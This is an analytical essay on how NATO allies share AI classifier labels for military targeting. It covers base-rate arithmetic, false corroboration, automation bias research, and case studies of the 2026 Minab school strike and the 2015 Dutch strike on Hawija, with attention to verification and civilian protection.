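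The set of attacks that every country permits shrinks quickly as more countries are consulted. If five countries each permit 90 out of 100 proposed attacks and their objections are unrelated, all five permit about 59. With 32 countries, the number falls to about 3. In practice the set would shrink more slowly, because many countries would object to the same attacks, such as one on a school. But it would still shrink, so the system should consult only the countries involved in a particular attack.

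A computer file can specify a minimum distance from a school, but it can't fully capture the law's ban on "excessive" civilian harm, because there is no agreed number for "excessive". A strict limit can also lead to deaths when the system is defending people. If one country's rule, meant to protect civilians, prevents an interceptor from launching at an armed drone approaching a barracks, the soldiers inside may die.

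Allies have at least three alternatives to applying the strictest limit. The system could follow the rule of the country that carries out the strike, follow the commander's rule, or use an opt-out, under which the attack would go ahead unless a country objected in time.

| Which rule applies | Speed | What an enemy could learn | Risk of paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest declared limit (Oktenli's proposal) | Fast, if software can check every condition | The combined limits, and perhaps each country's, if it breaks into the shared system | High, because one cautious country can stop the others |
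| The striking country's rule | Fast if the software holds the rule, slower if D's officer decides | D's limits only, which D can keep on its own computers | Low, because another country may be able to take over the strike |
| The commander's rule | Fast, with one rule for everyone | One common rule | Low at first, but countries may withdraw their forces |
| An opt-out | As slow as the time allowed for objections | Little in advance, though repeated objections reveal a pattern | Low, because silence counts as consent |

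Disclosing national limits is a problem because an enemy that obtained the list would know where to put its launchers. If D never attacks within 500 metres of a school, a launcher parked 400 metres from one is safe from D's aircraft. Countries could reduce this risk by keeping the limits on their own servers and answering each query with only "permitted" or "not permitted". An enemy with cheap decoys could still work out some of the limits by watching which decoys NATO attacks.

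NATO already combines two of these options. The commander's orders apply to everyone, but D can still withdraw its aircraft. This works reasonably well for planned strikes, because D's officer has time to refuse and the commander can look for another aircraft. The commander's rule would not be enough on its own, since an order from C can't authorise D's pilot to break D's law. An opt-out also suits planned strikes, but it becomes meaningless when the time limit is a few seconds. According to the article in War on the Rocks, the pace of the Iran war was about 86 seconds per decision. Under an opt-out, a national officer who missed a decision would have consented to it without knowing.

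The main weakness of NATO's present arrangement is that A has no clear veto once it has shared the label. A could solve this by attaching a condition to the label, for example that nobody may use it to propose a target until an analyst has seen the image. The headquarters would then check A's condition, the commander's orders and D's rules, without asking 29 other governments.

Oktenli's default makes the most sense for automatic engagements, in which nobody has time to object. Even then, it should cover only the countries whose equipment takes part, and those countries should agree on separate limits for defending people against an incoming attack. They also need to decide in advance who may relax a limit, because an officer won't have time to consult a ministry during a raid.

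The log and the rehearsal would be useful whichever rule the allies choose. In an exercise, D could secretly add a limit that forbids a planned strike. The staff in C would see whether the system blocks the strike, how long it takes to find another aircraft and whether the log identifies the right limit. The exercise could also include a limit that stops an interceptor from launching, to test whether the staff notice when the system is too cautious.

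### Keeping legal conclusions out of the label

Even if the officers agreed on a threshold, they still would not know what "valid target" meant for the school. The company can avoid that problem by having the classifier report only facts. It would report long crates at the gym door, a probable ammunition store, and children in the playground at 10:00, with the sensor, time and score for each observation. Each country would then add its own conclusion about whether it may attack.

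This makes errors easier to trace. If the crates held gym mats, the classifier or its user got the facts wrong, but if they held shells and D attacked during lessons, the error was in D's decision. It also keeps the software usable when the law or the circumstances change. A model trained on American decisions before 2023 about which targets were valid might have learned an approach that the Pentagon later revised. A classifier that labels objects "rocket launcher" or "school" doesn't need retraining when a lawyer changes the manual, and the label "school" is still correct when the school is closed for the holidays.

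NATO's own practice partly blurs the distinction between identifying a target as a matter of fact and judging it lawful to attack. Its doctrine on positive identification requires forces to determine that every target is a lawful military objective before attacking it. The alliance's Next Generation Targeting project is also meant to feed "legal thresholds" to an automated system.

Separating facts from law has drawbacks. A small country may not have enough lawyers to assess every target, and automatic air defences operate too quickly for each ally to reach its own conclusion. Many factual labels also contain a judgment. "Command post" describes what people do inside a building, and calling a vehicle "hostile" comes close to deciding whether to attack it. The company and the countries that use its software should therefore agree on what must be visible before the classifier may use each label.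 "Lorry with launch tubes" is safer than "enemy launcher" when the image shows the tubes but not who owns the lorry.

Software can still help to apply the law if it only raises objections. It could warn that a building is on the no-strike list, that D requires a second sensor or that lessons are in progress. The article in War on the Rocks suggests using AI similarly, to flag coalition partners' concerns and challenge proposed targets. The lack of a warning must not count as approval, because the software may have missed the children. The record for the school would have separate fields for the conclusions of the United States, Germany and D, each with the name of the officer who reached it. Each field would stay blank until that officer had decided.

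## Checking what the AI reports

A classifier that reports only facts can still get them wrong, and somebody has to catch the error before D's aircraft drops a bomb. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives this duty to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they are. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also tells commanders to take feasible precautions to verify a target.

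### What an officer must do with a label

Britain's 1998 declaration on the protocol defines "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. So the law does not require certainty. The officer with engagement authority does not have to look at every picture personally; commanders have long acted on reports from scouts and radar operators.

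Commanders who relied on scouts usually had some idea of how reliable those scouts were. In 2000, a committee working for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's air campaign of the year before and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must direct the forces to use available technical means to identify them. For an officer in C who receives a label from B's classifier, this seems to mean knowing roughly how often such labels are wrong in the present conditions, and looking at the image if there is one. If A has sent only the label, the officer can ask A for the image. An officer who had time for this and did none of it has probably not done everything feasible, even if the classifier gave the label a high score.

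At General Carpenter's 1,500 targets a day, there would be very little time to check each one. Lack of time is a good argument that Article 57 requires little checking of a launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy sets the pace. The argument is weak when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years and the attacker picks the date. People who design a process too fast for anyone to check have already decided that its targets will go unverified.

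### How many of the flags are right

Suppose A's drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. B's classifier finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles, such as lorries, tractors and buses. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%, so an officer with no other evidence should assume that a flagged vehicle is probably not a launcher.

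The general rule is easiest to state in odds. Multiply the odds before the flag by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate:

odds after = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate) = (1 ÷ 99) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.18

Odds of 0.18 to 1 are a probability of about 15%. The flag has multiplied the odds of a launcher by 18, which is useful, but launchers were so rare to begin with that the flagged object is still probably not one.

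This is also why even an honest supplier's test can mislead. If half the vehicles in the company's test set were launchers, about 95% of the program's flags would be correct, with the same error rates. A headquarters that read "95%" in the brochure and applied it to a country road, where far fewer vehicles are launchers, would greatly overestimate how many flags were correct.

A can make the classifier stricter by accepting only higher scores, or it can ask for a second opinion. The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 vehicles.

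| Arrangement | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Flags that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier (finds 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Stricter setting (finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 70 | about 50 | 59% | 30 |
| Two independent classifiers of the first kind, which must agree | 81 | about 25 | 77% | 19 |
| A second classifier that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | about 248 | 25% | 19 |
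| A second classifier that uses the same image and model | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |

The stricter setting also puts people at risk, because it misses 30 launchers that can kill them. If A only wants to decide where an analyst should look next, the loose setting is fine, since a false alarm takes a minute of the analyst's time. If C wants to propose targets, it needs the strict setting or a second source. One classifier can serve both purposes at different settings, provided that flags from the loose setting never reach the targeting staff without further checks.

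### Two allies with one picture

Two independent systems do much better than one, so an alliance with 32 sets of sensors should be very good at verification if its systems are independent. The last two rows of the table show the problem with assuming that they are.

Intelligence officers use the term "false corroboration" for reports that seem to confirm each other but come from the same source. For example, A's software might label the lorry by the barn a launcher. A sends the image to C, where another program gives it the same label. A also enters the launcher in a shared database, where an analyst in D finds it. D's red card holder now has matching reports from A, NATO and D's own staff, all based on a single photograph of irrigation pipes.

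Two reports that seem to confirm each other may share a source or an error. This can happen inside one army, but an analyst there can usually ask the office next door where a report came from. Allies often remove that information before they share a report, to hide how good their sensors are. Their classifiers may also have learned from the same pictures. Photographs of a new Russian launcher are scarce, so countries have good reason to pool them, and two companies that train on the same pool may build models that make the same mistakes. In some cases, two allies will have bought the same classifier. NATO's target database can also spread an old error to every ally that consults it.

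A well-painted wooden decoy would fool both A's camera and D's, whoever wrote the software. A radar or heat sensor has a better chance of exposing it because it measures something the painter did not copy. A second image from a different day helps with only some errors. It would show that the "launcher" had driven off to a field, but not that a decoy was made of wood.

C can detect the simplest duplicates automatically. If every label carries the hash of the image behind it, the software can count two labels with the same hash as one piece of evidence. This fails if somebody has cropped or compressed the image, so each label should also carry the sensor's identity and the time the image was taken. A can supply both in coded form if it doesn't want to reveal which drone took the image.

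### Measured accuracy

The best-known figure for Maven is that it identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated it in its coverage of the Iran war, along with a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and traced the numbers to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. They are out of date because image recognition has improved a great deal since, and neither the Pentagon nor NATO appears to have published a newer result for Maven. A single percentage also does not show how often the software missed launchers and how often it identified other objects as launchers, and the calculation above needs both rates.

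Older tests still show how a classifier can fail. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force program for finding targets was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One reported at the time that the Air Force had trained the program on images from one sensor at one angle and then given it images from another sensor at a steeper angle. A 90% score on the screen in C may therefore mean very little if B's company trained the classifier on images from somebody else's drones.

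Geography has a similar effect. For *WILDS*, a collection of tests of models on unfamiliar data, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise how buildings and land are used in satellite images taken before 2013. Its categories included schools and military facilities. On images from 2016 onwards, it was right about 53% of the time overall but only about 32% of the time in Africa, where it did worst. Newer models would score higher, but the gap between regions matters more than the scores because a respectable average can hide it.

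Camouflage is still a problem for people who build such systems. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because all of them are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, though he has nothing to gain from understating it. He thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets that are not hidden.

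The test report in A's approval file should therefore break down the results by region and type of camouflage as well as by label.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

NATO's answer to these problems is to have a person decide. This helps only if the person sometimes disagrees with the software when it is wrong, and experiments since the 1990s suggest that people do so less often than one would hope. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

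*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds followed the aid, even though they could all see the gauges.

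Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the study closest to target classification. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants judged first on their own. Some then received a suggestion, from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people relied on the adviser.

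If this holds for soldiers, a two-hour introduction to AI could make a targeting staff worse at catching errors. That is far from certain, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

Longer training does not seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%.

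In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Using the AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

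These experiments tested doctors and students rather than targeting officers, and no comparable experiment on NATO staff appears to be public. There is at least one allied case from combat. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had covered too little about recognising false alarms.

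### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to CNN and Bloomberg. The fullest account is Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

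Reported death tolls vary. That article puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in April the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Less than two weeks after the strike, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175. By then, the Pentagon was already describing the strike internally as a "targeting error".

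The school had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website. But the American database that informs targeting still listed the location as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

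At least one American analyst saw changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Nobody who prepared the strike seems to have read the analyst's note.

A second warning did reach the people in charge. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts on records that needed to be verified again (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). *Culisele atacului american*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the same report, says a target with such an alert needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the list. Senior commanders disregarded the alerts. Two sources cited in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) gave the reason as "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for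 the start of the war.

Analysts were meanwhile trying to update thousands of records. They started with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and did not get to all the fixed targets before the bombing began. This order is understandable, since a mobile launcher's record can be out of date within hours. But analysts could have checked the record of a naval base months earlier, because the base does not move.

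The accounts are not fully consistent. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. If the wall was complete by 2017 and the playground was visible in 2018, images of that age should have shown it. The images may have been older than reported or too poor in quality, or perhaps nobody compared them with anything. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the first targets was more than ten years old, which would better explain why the school did not appear.

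### What Maven did and what its users expected

The staff of US Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other possible targets. Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, the staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg.

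According to the same officials, some at Centcom relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Most laboratory studies of automation bias test whether people accept a wrong answer from a machine. In the Minab case, some staff apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound, but the software may never have been able to give such warnings.

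This is stranger because, according to CNN, some software did flag stale records. Commanders may have overridden the alerts early on, and staff who came across the target later in Maven may have seen no warning. Each group could then have believed that the other had dealt with the age of the data. No published evidence shows whether this happened.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. People familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, the company nevertheless added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence on a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies.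 It's a pity they were added only after the strike, though this doesn't prove that the contract required them earlier.

A human review might also have helped. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists looked at the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine. They include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which seems likely to have turned up a school, though the officials weren't sure that it would have been enough.

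### Whether people or the software were at fault

Many people with relevant experience think the software is a distraction. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were to blame because they had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, guessed much the same. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

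They are right about the original error. No classifier mistook an image of the school for a naval base. People had mislabelled the site years before and failed to correct the label, and armed forces made such errors long before they had AI. People can also mislabel a building from recent images. In 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed a family's home in Mosul after the coalition misread recent drone surveillance and took the house for an Islamic State headquarters. A decent image classifier given a recent photograph of the Minab site might have saved the school.

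The software may still have contributed to the error. Somebody might have looked at the picture in the hours that Maven saved. Users who believe that a program checks for stale data have less reason to check for it themselves, and the Pentagon's investigators reportedly counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. The officials who spoke to Semafor did so months before those findings leaked. Even if a person made the final call, as Petraeus believes, that person may not have had any means of knowing better. In this case, "human error" and "too much trust in the software" largely describe the same event.

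### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or a strike on the base next door. The mission found no sign that the school was in military use.

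The mission held that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The alerts that CNN described would support this finding, since a commander who overrides a warning about old data knows at least that the data is old. A defender of the commanders would answer that an old record of a naval base is usually still correct, and that knowing the record is old does not amount to knowing that the site may be a school.

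The mission's evidence has limits. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair told the Human Rights Council that it had studied satellite images and video but had no access to Iran. The chair also said it had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which mostly concerns Iran's repression of its own people. The mission does not seem to have seen the Pentagon's files. It also wrote that the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the American accounts. Coverage of the report differs on the name of the crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports the launching of indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The quotations in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) support the Global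 Issues version.

The State Department gives the report no credibility, and a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the Pentagon's internal report on the strike would not come out before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections are over, and the internal report does not appear to have been released. An ally that runs Maven in its own headquarters therefore can't find out officially what went wrong.

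### Checks that would have caught these errors

The checks that would have exposed the school or the farm lorry can all be done with existing technology. The times below are rough guesses for checking one target, assuming the image or sensor is available.

| Check | What it would have exposed | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a recent image of every fixed target | The fence, the separate entrance and the playground | 10 minutes |
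| Search maps, websites and social media | The school's own website | 5 minutes |
| Connect all systems that hold analysts' remarks | The note from 2019 | Almost none, after months of software work |
| Keep an overridden warning attached to the target, with the name of whoever overrode it | The age of the record, for everyone later in the chain | Seconds |
| Have an analyst judge the image before seeing the AI's label | The irrigation pipes, if they are visible | 2 minutes |
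| Use a second sensor of a different kind | A wooden decoy, or pipes under a tarpaulin | Minutes to an hour, and the launcher may leave |

Together, the first two checks take 15 minutes per target, so 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 30 analysts. The Americans had thousands of records to update, so the true figure was higher; 5,000 records would take the same analysts about 42 hours each. That is a lot in the last days before a war, but the base had been in the database for years, and the United States chose when the war began.

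Checking A's 585 flags at two minutes each would take under 20 hours, or about two hours each for ten analysts. Checking all 10,000 vehicles would take more than 330 hours, so the classifier saves more than 310 hours even if a person checks every flag.

The analysts' look alone won't be enough, however. Suppose they are right 84% of the time about both launchers and other vehicles, and that their mistakes are independent of the software's. They would pass about 76 of the 90 launchers and wrongly pass about 79 of the 495 other vehicles, so about half of the remaining targets would still be wrong. Adding an independent radar system with the same error rates as B's classifier would leave about 68 launchers and 4 other vehicles. About 94% of those targets would be launchers, but 32 of the original 100 launchers would be missed. A headquarters can reasonably accept that many misses on a quiet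 border but not under rocket fire.

When officers see the AI's answer also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them decide before they saw it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than AI explanations did. People also liked them least, so officers would probably ask to have the feature removed.

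C can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding known errors to their queue, much as airports insert pictures of guns into screeners' X-ray images. If staff approve a planted image of a tractor as a launcher, the headquarters learns this from a test rather than from a mistaken strike. One planted image in fifty would add about 2% to the workload. It must be impossible to confuse the planted images with live targets after the test, and the system must remove them before any list leaves the room.

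When a launcher may fire within a minute, there isn't time for most of these checks. Someone can still open the image, check whether the supposed second source is the same photograph, and ask D's crew to look before releasing the weapon. If there isn't time for that either, the commander may still order the strike to protect people under attack, but the strike record should show that nobody had checked the label.

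## Striking on an ally's intelligence

Most of these checks require the image or the sensor, and D has neither. A, B's company and the headquarters in C have all finished their work by the time D's officer sees the target. D must still verify the target, but how much it can check depends largely on what its allies will show it.

The fullest public account of a country striking on an ally's intelligence comes from the Sorgdrager Commission (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025), which investigated a Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija in June 2015. Its chair was the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager. No AI was involved in the strike, but much of what went wrong could happen again when the intelligence is a classifier's label.

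### What D can ask to see

D's crew receives a target pack before a planned strike. In the American-led coalition against Islamic State, the pack set out where the bombs should land, which weapons to use, why the target mattered and how much damage to expect around it. D's red card holder can ask for more information, such as sharper images, their dates or how long the site was watched, or for a different time of attack. D will rarely get the raw reports, the names of sources or a login to the system that holds them.

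All countries, including the Netherlands, withhold such things, but not equally. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form the Five Eyes, who share intelligence with each other and in principle with nobody else. Three of the five are in NATO, so the other 29 NATO members are outside the group. The coalition's air headquarters in Qatar had one intelligence cell for everybody, one for the Five Eyes and one that only Americans could enter.

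There are good reasons to limit what an intelligence report reveals about its origin, because revealing too much can get someone killed. An informant told the Sorgdrager Commission that he had to drive 15 minutes out of Hawija to get a phone signal, and that Islamic State killed a relative it caught making a call.

The usual compromise is a "tearline", a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without its source. By the spring of 2015 the Americans were also bending the rules a little. They sometimes let Dutch officers look over their shoulders or read a document in a corner, and showed them sharp images for missions that Dutch aircraft might fly. One red card holder said he could sometimes tell what the Americans thought from their faces.

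### How Hawija became a target

American intelligence located the target, a group of warehouses, in December 2014. Analysts at an air base in Virginia concluded from four reports that Islamic State was making car bombs in the warehouses. The CIA agreed, based on four human sources, but noted a risk of collateral damage because of the "adjacent residential neighbourhood". Thirteen image scans between December and April showed activity on only three occasions. Observers also detected home-made explosives about six times, but the papers shown to the allies gave no quantities.

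A computer program then estimated the harm to civilians. The first plan used five 500-pound-class bombs and was apparently rated "CDE-5 High", which implies a risk of civilian deaths. The coalition's limit on such deaths at the time was zero. Planners switched to one 500-pound-class bomb and five lighter, more precise ones, which lowered the rating to "CDE-5 Low". The new estimate was that a daytime strike would kill one civilian, the site's guard, and a night strike would kill none.

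The program ignored secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off explosives stored at the target. According to the American manual, they are left out because nobody can consistently measure or predict them, so the commander judges the risk from experience. The estimate for a car-bomb factory therefore left out the main danger.

On 29 May 2015 a coalition board confirmed the target, and three hours later Lieutenant General Terry, the American who commanded the operation, approved it at a second board. According to that board's papers, the strike was expected to "moderately degrade" the production of car bombs for fighting around Bayji. Anyone weighing civilian harm against military advantage would want to know that the expected effect was moderate, but when the Commission asked the Dutch officers about this second board, they could not identify it.

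The formal request to the Dutch came on 31 May. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the lighter bombs, and the Americans were probably using theirs in Syria.

### What the red card holders knew

Two Dutch pilots shared the red card holder's job in Qatar, and both had arrived that month. They knew that the target was a car-bomb factory in an industrial area and that the estimate for a night attack was zero deaths, but they did not know about the CIA's remark. One told the Sorgdrager Commission that there were no homes within a few hundred metres, but three residential districts lay in a half circle around the site. The Commission also thinks it very plausible that displaced families were living in the industrial zone itself.

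The plan set the strike for 21:00, when people in Hawija would be outside to cool off, so the two Dutch officers insisted on midnight. The American planner resisted because he would have to reschedule a tanker aircraft, but then agreed. The Commission credits the officers with taking an extra precaution.

They had little help. The Dutch legal adviser was in Jordan with the aircraft, because the Five Eyes rules had originally made it pointless to post one in Qatar. The coalition relaxed those rules for other allies' lawyers in February, but the Dutch adviser didn't reach Qatar until the end of June. An expert from Dutch military intelligence followed in mid-2016. Denmark had sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer from the start. When the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer thought the evidence was too weak.

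The Dutch had also agreed not to question what they saw. Their senior representative at US Central Command said of the arrangement, "intel was intel and we trusted each other". The commander of the Dutch detachment, formally the red card holder, said the Netherlands would carry out an attack if the Americans thought the target was good enough.

It is unclear whether a better team would have stopped the strike. The Commission blames the deaths on the intelligence services' failure to notice how much explosive was in the warehouses, and American officials told it they had no information suggesting there was so much. A Dutch analyst in Qatar could hardly have discovered the amount, but could have asked about it, and nobody would have known the answer.

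The government later told parliament that experts had separately assessed the risk of secondary explosions. The Commission found no trace of such an assessment, and both red card holders said they had not made one.

Treffers (2020), in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah*, reports that another ally had turned the strike down, citing one unnamed senior officer who was not Dutch. The Commission finds this implausible because no other ally had the lighter bombs and the coalition did not hand out targets at that early stage. This is a good argument against a formal refusal of the final plan, but a weaker one against an objection to the earlier plan with heavier bombs, which one of the red card holders suggested as the origin of the story. Either way, the Dutch officers should have been able to find out whether another ally had objected, and why.

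### The explosion and what parliament heard

Two F-16s released their bombs just after midnight, 8 to 16 kilometres from the target. At that distance the pilots could see the warehouses but not people. The first bomb failed to explode. The second set off a blast so large that smoke hid the impact of the other four. *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of an American military investigation, reported 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. It concluded that civilians had probably died but that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict. According to an internal Dutch email that Treffers quotes, the coalition calculated that the site had probably held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives.

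At least 70 civilians died. The Dutch peace organisation PAX puts the figure at 85 or more in PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager*.

In their mission report, the pilots recorded damage around the target but answered "no" for each of the six bombs to the question about collateral damage or civilian casualties, although the form also offered "unknown". The detachment commander also answered "no" in his report because he had seen no "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025).

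On 15 June, US Central Command informed the Dutch ministry that the reports of civilian deaths were credible. Eight days later the government told parliament that, as far as it knew, Dutch air strikes in Iraq had not killed any civilians. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* reports that Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, told MPs the pilots could have aborted the mission over safety concerns. The lighter bombs were guided by GPS, and a pilot cannot steer such a bomb away after releasing it. In October 2019, the Dutch public learned from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC who had bombed Hawija.

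Even after the strike, the Dutch could not see everything the Americans had. The ministry received the main American investigation report in January 2016 with the CIA's remark blacked out. It first read that passage in the version the two news organisations obtained in 2020 under the American freedom of information law. D could also end up learning about its own strike through a newspaper's records request.

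The ministry was also careless with its own evidence. It told the Commission that later footage had overwritten the video a Dutch F-16 took on the morning after the strike. In March 2025, two months after the Commission reported, the ministry announced that it had found the video. A second inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). The minister and senior officials had watched a compilation containing fragments of the video on 9 June 2015, two weeks before parliament was told that no civilians had died. In an addendum of January 2026, the Commission concluded that it must have been clear to those viewers that civilian deaths were extremely likely.

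### What a machine-made label would repeat

The label in Hawija was correct, because the warehouses were a car-bomb factory. But nobody knew how much explosive they held, and the Dutch did not know who lived next door. A perfect classifier would have returned "car-bomb factory" with a high score, without providing either fact. D has to guard against this danger as well as wrong identifications, like those of the farm lorry and the house in Mosul.

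The CIA's caveat never reached the Dutch. The Commission does not think the Americans deliberately withheld a warning, and the CIA's remark may have influenced the choice of lighter bombs, but the Dutch had no way of knowing that. An AI label would make such a caveat more likely to be lost. An analyst can express doubt in a written report, and someone would have to decide to remove it, whereas a label with a score and coordinates has no room for doubt unless its designers add a field.

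The damage estimate is the closest thing in this case to an AI output. A program with a known limitation produced a short, official-looking rating, and the rating reached more people than the warning in the manual did. D's officer would be in the same position with a classifier trained without images of snow, if the only record of that weakness were in a test report in A.

Some of the informal checks would disappear. An officer who doubts an American analyst can ask a question or watch the analyst's reaction. The officer can do neither with software, and the analyst who passes on its label may know no more about the label than D does. The Dutch representative believed that every target needed at least three separate sources, but D can't rule out false corroboration without some information about those sources.

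AI would also shorten the time available to consider a strike request. The coalition watched Hawija for half a year, and the Dutch had two days to consider the request. If software finds the target on the morning of the request, D may have only minutes to decide.

The false reports to parliament had nothing to do with targeting technology, and a classifier would not cause such reports. But a complete log would make them easier to disprove if D holds a copy.

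### What the Netherlands changed

The Dutch cabinet accepted the Commission's recommendations in its *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* of 14 March 2025, and apologised. The defence minister repeated the apology in Hawija in January 2026.

The biggest change for D's purposes is that a national approval team, which must include legal and intelligence expertise, now has to consent to every strike in missions where the Netherlands expects to use such a team. The old red card holder could only stop a strike, so the strike went ahead if that officer did nothing. The Dutch had already used an approval team in Iraq in 2018. The cabinet wants the team to sit wherever the relevant information comes together, with targeting specialists at home to help it judge the intelligence. It concedes that the exact place depends on the mission and on whether partners agree. This is the weak point,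 since the Five Eyes can still keep the team out.

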